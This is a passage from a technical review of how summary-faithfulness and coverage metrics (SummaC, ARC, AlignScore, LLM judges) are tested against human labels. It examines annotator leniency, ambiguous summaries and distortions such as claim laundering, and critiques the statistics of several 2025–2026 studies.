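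Later work has focused on coverage. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that reduce a large collection of short arguments on one side of a topic to a few main points. For each of 126 outputs, four annotators counted how many points from a reference list it covered and how many of its own points were distinct.

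The direction of comparison affected how well two of the automatic scores tested correlated with human judgements of coverage. The first score finds the best match in the reference list for each generated point and averages the results, as SummaC-ZS does with the source text. Its correlation was close to zero. The second finds the best match in the output for each reference point. When an NLI-based metric was used for matching, the Pearson correlation rose to 0.27 over all topics and to 0.37 within a single topic and side. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, reached 0.77 and 0.80 by counting covered points much as the annotators did.

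These figures can't show whether any score detects unfaithful arguments. Altemeyer and colleagues did not collect faithfulness ratings, and an invented argument would not reduce an output's coverage as long as the output also contained the real ones.

### Running SummaC backwards

In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2026) reversed SummaC's inputs, using the summary as the premise and a list of the source's most important arguments as the hypothesis. The score therefore fell whenever the summary left out one of those arguments. The concession-only summary of the rent-cap editorial would correctly get a low score, because it would entail the concession but not the rebuttal or the thesis.

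Elaraby and Litman used long Canadian court opinions, in which judges set out an issue, reasons and a conclusion. The human ratings came from *Adding Argumentation into Human Evaluation of Long Document Abstractive Summarization*, in which Elaraby, Xu and colleagues wrote guidelines for judging how well a legal summary covers the arguments. Two legal experts rated 90 summaries on a four-point scale, and Elaraby and Litman kept the 87 on which the experts differed by no more than a point.

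| Metric | Kendall's tau | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| SummaC-ZS, by sentence | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| SummaC-ZS, whole text | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SummaC-Conv, by sentence | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| ARC with GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.59 |

ARC, the study's own method, has a language model break each important argument into single facts and check whether the summary contains each one. It ranked first, but its lead is modest given the sample of 87 summaries. SummaC-ZS did respectably for a tool built for the opposite check, whether the source supports the summary, but it did no better than counting shared words. The results are evidence only about coverage, and they depend on human annotations of which arguments are important, which most newspapers and parliaments don't have.

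ARC also separates facts that a summary leaves out from facts that it gets wrong. Elaraby and Litman used it to assess how eight open models, with one to 14 billion parameters, summarised 100 court opinions. With GPT-4o as the judge, the summaries omitted 36% to 56% of the facts in the important arguments, depending on the model, and misreported only 2% to 5%. Omissions were also far more common than misreported facts in summaries of scientific articles. If summaries of political debates are similar, a metric that checks only the statements in a summary will miss the most common fault. The true gap may be smaller, because ARC looks only for facts on its list and would not count an argument that the summariser made up as an error.

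## How far people agree on what is faithful

Testing metrics against human labels works only if the labels are sound. Annotators may overlook errors or apply a looser rule than the benchmark assumes. Some summaries also have no single right label because careful readers interpret them differently.

### Does one error spoil a summary?

Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Many benchmarks have only one label per summary, so it is hard to tell whether the annotators applied this rule. *Averaging Bias* investigates whether they instead accept summaries that are mostly right.

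Five open language models labeled each sentence of every summary in four benchmarks 1 if the source supported it and 0 if not. The researchers combined the labels in two ways. The strict score is the lowest label, and the average score is the mean of the labels. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence has a strict score of 0 and an average score of 0.67. The table shows the Pearson correlation of each score with the benchmark's label for the whole summary.

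| Judge | AggreFact-CNN, strict / average | AggreFact-Other, strict / average | DiverSumm, strict / average | HaluEval, strict / average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
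| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

If annotators applied the strict rule and the judge made no mistakes, the strict score would always equal the human label, while the average sometimes would not. The paper proves that the strict score still outperforms the average as long as the judge's error rate stays below a threshold that depends on the benchmark. If the average matches or outperforms the strict score, the annotators were probably lenient.

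The average did better than the strict rule with all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and with three of the five on the other two benchmarks. But the two clearest results are weak evidence about annotators. HaluEval treats CNN/DM reference summaries as faithful and false versions that ChatGPT wrote on request as unfaithful, so its labels don't come from annotators. AggreFact-Other consists mainly of answers to questions, and more than half of the 61 sentences that the researchers inspected by hand were fragments or otherwise unclear. On this benchmark, even a rule that accepts any text with one supported sentence matched the labels better than the strict rule did with all five judges. The judges probably flagged too many sentences, since annotators are unlikely to have been that lenient.

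AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) and DiverSumm (longer summaries of reports, papers, news and meetings) are more relevant. Most of the differences there are within the margin of error, and false alarms could explain them, because they lower the strict score more than the average. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of faithful sentences, a fully faithful three-sentence summary keeps its strict score of 1 only 73% of the time, and an eight-sentence one 43% of the time.

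The researchers measured the judges' error rates on 25 summaries per benchmark and report that even the confidence intervals lie below the thresholds, but their detailed figures contradict this. On AggreFact-CNN the threshold is 17.5%, and every judge's interval extends above it. The interval for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge, runs from 4% to 22%. The small differences don't rule out unreliable annotators, either. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the average led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from annotators who accepted any summary with at least half its sentences right.

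### Errors behind the label "faithful"

An audit of individual summaries gives more direct evidence. The researchers called a summary suspicious if it was labeled "faithful" but all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. They took up to 25 suspicious summaries per benchmark and checked the sentences that all five judges had flagged.

| Benchmark | Suspicious share of "faithful" summaries | Flagged sentences checked | Confirmed as errors |
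|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 28 | 22 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 10 | 5 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 27 | 24 |

On AggreFact-Other, the remaining six sentences were unclear and none was plainly faithful. If the sample is typical, roughly three in ten of that benchmark's "faithful" labels are wrong. The news summaries look much better, with only 15 suspicious cases in AggreFact-CNN. The true number of errors is probably higher, because a case counted only if all five judges noticed the error.

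The audit can't show why annotators accepted these texts. They may have decided that a single error didn't matter, or they may have missed it. For 300 of the 1,017 summaries in AggreFact-CNN, annotators marked individual words or phrases as errors, and the benchmark's developers applied the strict rule afterwards. Those annotators could have missed an error, but they weren't giving an overall rating in which the rest of the summary could outweigh it.

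One of the audit's verdicts, on a summary of an opinion piece, is doubtful. The HaluEval summary attributes a view to "CNN's Carol Costello". The audit counts this as an attribution error because Costello wrote the piece in the first person and the summary presents the view as a quotation. But a summary of a column should name the columnist, so many readers would consider the attribution correct.

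Similar errors occur within sentences. A language model split sentences from TofuEval's interviews and council meetings into about five small claims each. In 13.9% of the sentences that people had labelled faithful, all five judges rejected at least one claim. The researchers checked ten of these sentences and confirmed errors in four. One sentence stated that a city will provide land for housing, but the source reports only a recommendation to approve the terms. Confusing a proposal with a decision would be a serious fault in a summary of a political debate. The other six sentences were not confirmed as errors, so the 13.9% overstates the problem.

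### A leniency that metrics could share

SummaC-ZS and AlignScore also average their sentence scores, so a summary can pass despite a fabricated sentence. If the annotator also missed or excused the fabrication, the benchmark treats the metric's result as correct. Part of the metrics' agreement with people may therefore arise because both pass summaries with isolated errors, and a stricter metric that flagged those errors would score lower on the benchmark.

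In the tests by Laban and colleagues, averaging the sentence scores worked better than taking the lowest one. Lenient labels could help explain this, but so could false alarms from the NLI model. Nobody has measured how much each contributes. To find out, researchers could label each sentence separately, apply the strict rule by computer, and check whether averaging still works better.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a suitable way to collect such labels. In its first round, two annotators labelled each sentence of an answer, and up to four more joined if the two disagreed. The label for the whole answer is the strictest of its sentence labels. This prevents annotators from excusing an error because the rest of the answer is good, though they can still miss errors.

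Human labels can also be too harsh. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries from SummEval and from the CNN/DM set that Wang, Cho and Lewis collected. Two of the researchers then reviewed 141 cases in which at least one model disagreed with the human label. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 55 of 63 cases on SummEval and 15 of 21 on the CNN/DM set.

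The SummEval labels contain mistakes in both directions. Reviewers agreed with the models in all 34 cases where the models found an error in a summary labelled faithful, and in 21 of the 29 cases where the models accepted a summary labelled unfaithful. Some of the harsh labels are probably due to the rule that a summary needed three perfect scores to count as faithful.

However, the review favoured the models. The reviewers saw each model's reasons but no reasons for the original label. If the reviewers disagreed, the final label was decided by a majority vote that counted the original label, the two models' labels and the two reviewers' labels. Two models that agreed therefore needed only one reviewer to agree with them. The high rates are good evidence that some labels are wrong, but they don't reliably show how many.

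### Summaries with two fair readings

Checking a summary again can catch an error that an annotator missed, but it can't settle every case. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* calls a summary ambiguous if it has several reasonable interpretations that lead to different verdicts. In one example, a summary says that Angela Merkel made a remark "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is faithful if it means that she spoke after Brexit and after Trump's comments on climate change, but unfaithful if it means that Trump commented on both.

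The paper sorts such cases into 16 types in three main groups. The shares are for sentences from summaries of council meetings, and another 7% fit none of the groups.

| Group | Why the verdict is uncertain | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | The summary draws a conclusion that the source doesn't state | Parents who rescued a boy from a pit "jumped in" | 29% |
| Meaning | The wording is vague or has several senses | A "converted trawler" becomes a "fishing boat" | 29% |
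| Context | The summary detaches information from its context or merges separate points | Doubts about cannabis for some conditions seem to cover all of them | 34% |

In one type of implicit reasoning that is especially relevant to editorials, the summariser combines something in the source with a moral or social belief that the source leaves unstated. Suppose a summary of the rent-cap editorial said that tenants are being treated unjustly. The writer says that families are "being thrown out of their homes" but never uses the word "unjust". Readers who consider these evictions obviously unjust may accept the summary, while others may think it adds a judgement.

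Professional linguists examined 770 sentences from TofuEval's council-meeting summaries, and 131 of them, or 17%, ended up labeled ambiguous. At first, the linguists agreed only moderately on which sentences were ambiguous, with a kappa of about 0.40. Kappa rose to about 0.73 after two experts reviewed the answers and made the final decisions, so the higher figure doesn't measure independent agreement.

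When the researchers excluded the ambiguous sentences, automatic evaluators became more accurate and agreed better with the human faithfulness labels. Excluding almost any group of difficult cases would also raise accuracy. The experiment didn't measure whether annotators agreed better with one another about faithfulness. There was also no comparison with neutral text, so we can't tell from the 17% figure whether opinion makes ambiguity more common.

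### Distortions in summaries and in stories

Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, examined changes more relevant to opinionated text. They had three language models rewrite 2,000 news articles as summaries about half as long as the original and as stories of about 200 words. Each story told the events from the viewpoint of an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a perpetrator or a historian. The two models that had not written a text then checked it for six distortions. The dataset, ReTold-2k, keeps the two models' verdicts separate.

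The table gives the percentage of texts with each distortion, averaged over the judges. For stories, it leaves out changes that a judge considered justified by the narrator's viewpoint. No change in a summary could count as justified this way.

| Distortion | What happens | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim laundering | A claim loses its attribution and becomes plain fact | 44.9 | 34.0 |
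| Selective omission | Important content disappears without need | 43.7 | 32.9 |
| Invented addition | New facts or evaluations appear | 41.7 | 54.6 |
| Vanishing actor | A harmful act loses the person who did it | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Causal fading | A stated cause becomes a mere coincidence or sequence | 2.4 | 16.9 |
| Role reversal | Perpetrator and victim change places | 0.0 | 1.2 |

The claim-laundering result suggests that ordinary summaries often make the same error as the claim-as-fact summary of the rent-cap editorial. But the rate has a standard deviation of 24.5 points between judges, so it depends heavily on which model is judging. The definition is also broad. Park and colleagues want *contested* claims to keep their attribution, but they prompt the judge to flag any attributed claim that the summary states as fact. Dropping "police said" from a report that a road had reopened would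 count as much as dropping "Landlords say" from a disputed forecast.

Vanishing actors, causal fading and role reversal, which Park and colleagues call accountability distortions, were rare in summaries and much more common in stories. One article reported that a man had allegedly raped his former partner. In the corresponding story, their conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault", which makes it sound as if nobody had committed it.

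Park and colleagues also checked each claim in the stories for contradictions with the article. Of the 1,445 stories that were not about neutral events such as sport and trade, 562 contained no contradiction. At least one judge found an accountability distortion in 34.0% of those 562, but both judges agreed that there was one in only 27 of them (4.8%). The check can therefore pass a distorted story, though how often is uncertain. Park and colleagues did not run this check on the summaries, and its results for stories don't cover claim laundering. They also did not run SummaC or AlignScore, which might have given some of the distorted stories low scores because they measure support, a stricter test than the absence of contradiction.

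### Disagreement about blame

The judges disagreed in 65.9% of accountability judgements that implicated a perpetrator and in 2.7% of the others. Park and colleagues conclude that models disagree most where responsibility is at stake. Their method exaggerates the contrast, because a judgement could implicate a perpetrator only if at least one judge had found a distortion, so all the cases in which both judges agreed there was none fall into the other group.

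Even judges who flagged stories at random would produce a large gap under this rule. If two judges each flag ten of 100 stories at random, they will typically have one flagged story in common. They then disagree on 18 of the 19 stories that at least one of them flagged, or 95%, and on none of the other 81. The real judges may still find questions of blame unusually hard, but the two percentages don't establish that they do.

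Three of the paper's authors relabelled 50 disputed cases without seeing the judges' verdicts. They marked each case as having no distortion, a distortion justified by the narrator's viewpoint, or a distortion without that justification.

| What the judges had disputed | Cases | All three people agreed | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a distortion had occurred | 32 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Whether the distortion was justified | 18 | 2 | -0.07 |

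A kappa of -0.07 means that agreement was slightly worse than chance. Of the 18 cases in the second row, one person considered 15 justified and none unjustified, while another considered two justified and 12 unjustified. They evidently disagreed about how much freedom a narrator should have.

The researchers chose only cases that had already divided the models, so these figures don't measure how far people agree on ordinary texts. The -0.07 also comes entirely from stories, since the judges couldn't disagree about justification in a summary. The figures therefore don't show that people can't agree on whether summaries are faithful. The 0.38 is more relevant to summaries because it measures agreement on whether the text had changed the facts at all, though that agreement is still modest.

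### Would better questions restore agreement?

Contested text may limit how accurate any metric can be. If people's labels for a sentence are as random as a coin toss, even an ideal metric will match only half of them. If this is true of all 131 ambiguous sentences among the 770 from council meetings, and a fifth of the 770 are labelled "unfaithful", an ideal metric would have a balanced accuracy of about 87%. AlignScore and GPT-4 both scored lower than this on TofuEval's council meetings, so ambiguity could explain some of their errors but not all.

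Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, provide further evidence that metrics make mistakes even on clear cases. They labelled 2,044 summary sentences and put unclear cases in separate categories. About 9% of the sentences could be verified only with outside knowledge, such as the fact that golfers who win the Masters receive a green jacket. Fewer than 1% could be read in ways that led to different labels. With both groups excluded, the larger version of MiniCheck still had a balanced accuracy of only 60.8%, while GPT-5 with access to relevant web pages reached 83.6%.

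The other possibility is that people disagree because the questions are vague. The small share of ambiguous sentences in Ding and colleagues' data gives this some support. They have a category for statements that the source implies but doesn't state, so annotators can classify as supported many deductions that might count as ambiguous in the council-meeting study. However, a second annotator reviewed the first one's labels, so the data don't show whether two people working independently would agree.

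Annotators also seem to give more consistent scores when they judge smaller units of text. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) compared ratings of whole summaries with yes-or-no judgements of individual clauses, averaged into a score out of 100. On summaries of science fiction stories, judging clauses reduced the standard deviation between annotators from 18.5 to 6.8. Part of this improvement comes from averaging, so annotators with similar scores may still disagree about where the errors are. For example, two annotators who each reject a different one of 20 clauses both give the summary 95.

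Much of the disagreement about attribution is over which rule to apply. Ding and colleagues treat quotations from clear sources as reliable and allow a summary to state their content as fact, a convention they borrow from how people read academic papers. Park and colleagues count dropping the attribution in this way as claim laundering. A metric that penalises dropped attributions will therefore do well on Park and colleagues' labels and badly on Ding and colleagues', however accurately it detects them. The more permissive rule is unsuitable for editorials, whose writers often quote opponents to reject what they say.

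Better questions could resolve much of this disagreement. For the claim-as-fact summary, annotators could answer whether the editorial itself asserts that a cap will stop new building or only reports that landlords say so, which should be easy to agree on. Whether "some families are moving" acceptably reports that families are "being thrown out of their homes" depends more on what the reader wants, just as experts and crowd workers differed in how much they valued moral framing. It would help to specify the summary's purpose in the question, such as a neutral briefing or an account of the writer's feelings. Where people still disagree, Park and colleagues recommend publishing every judge's answer and comparing a metric with each of them, since a majority label would hide the disagreement.
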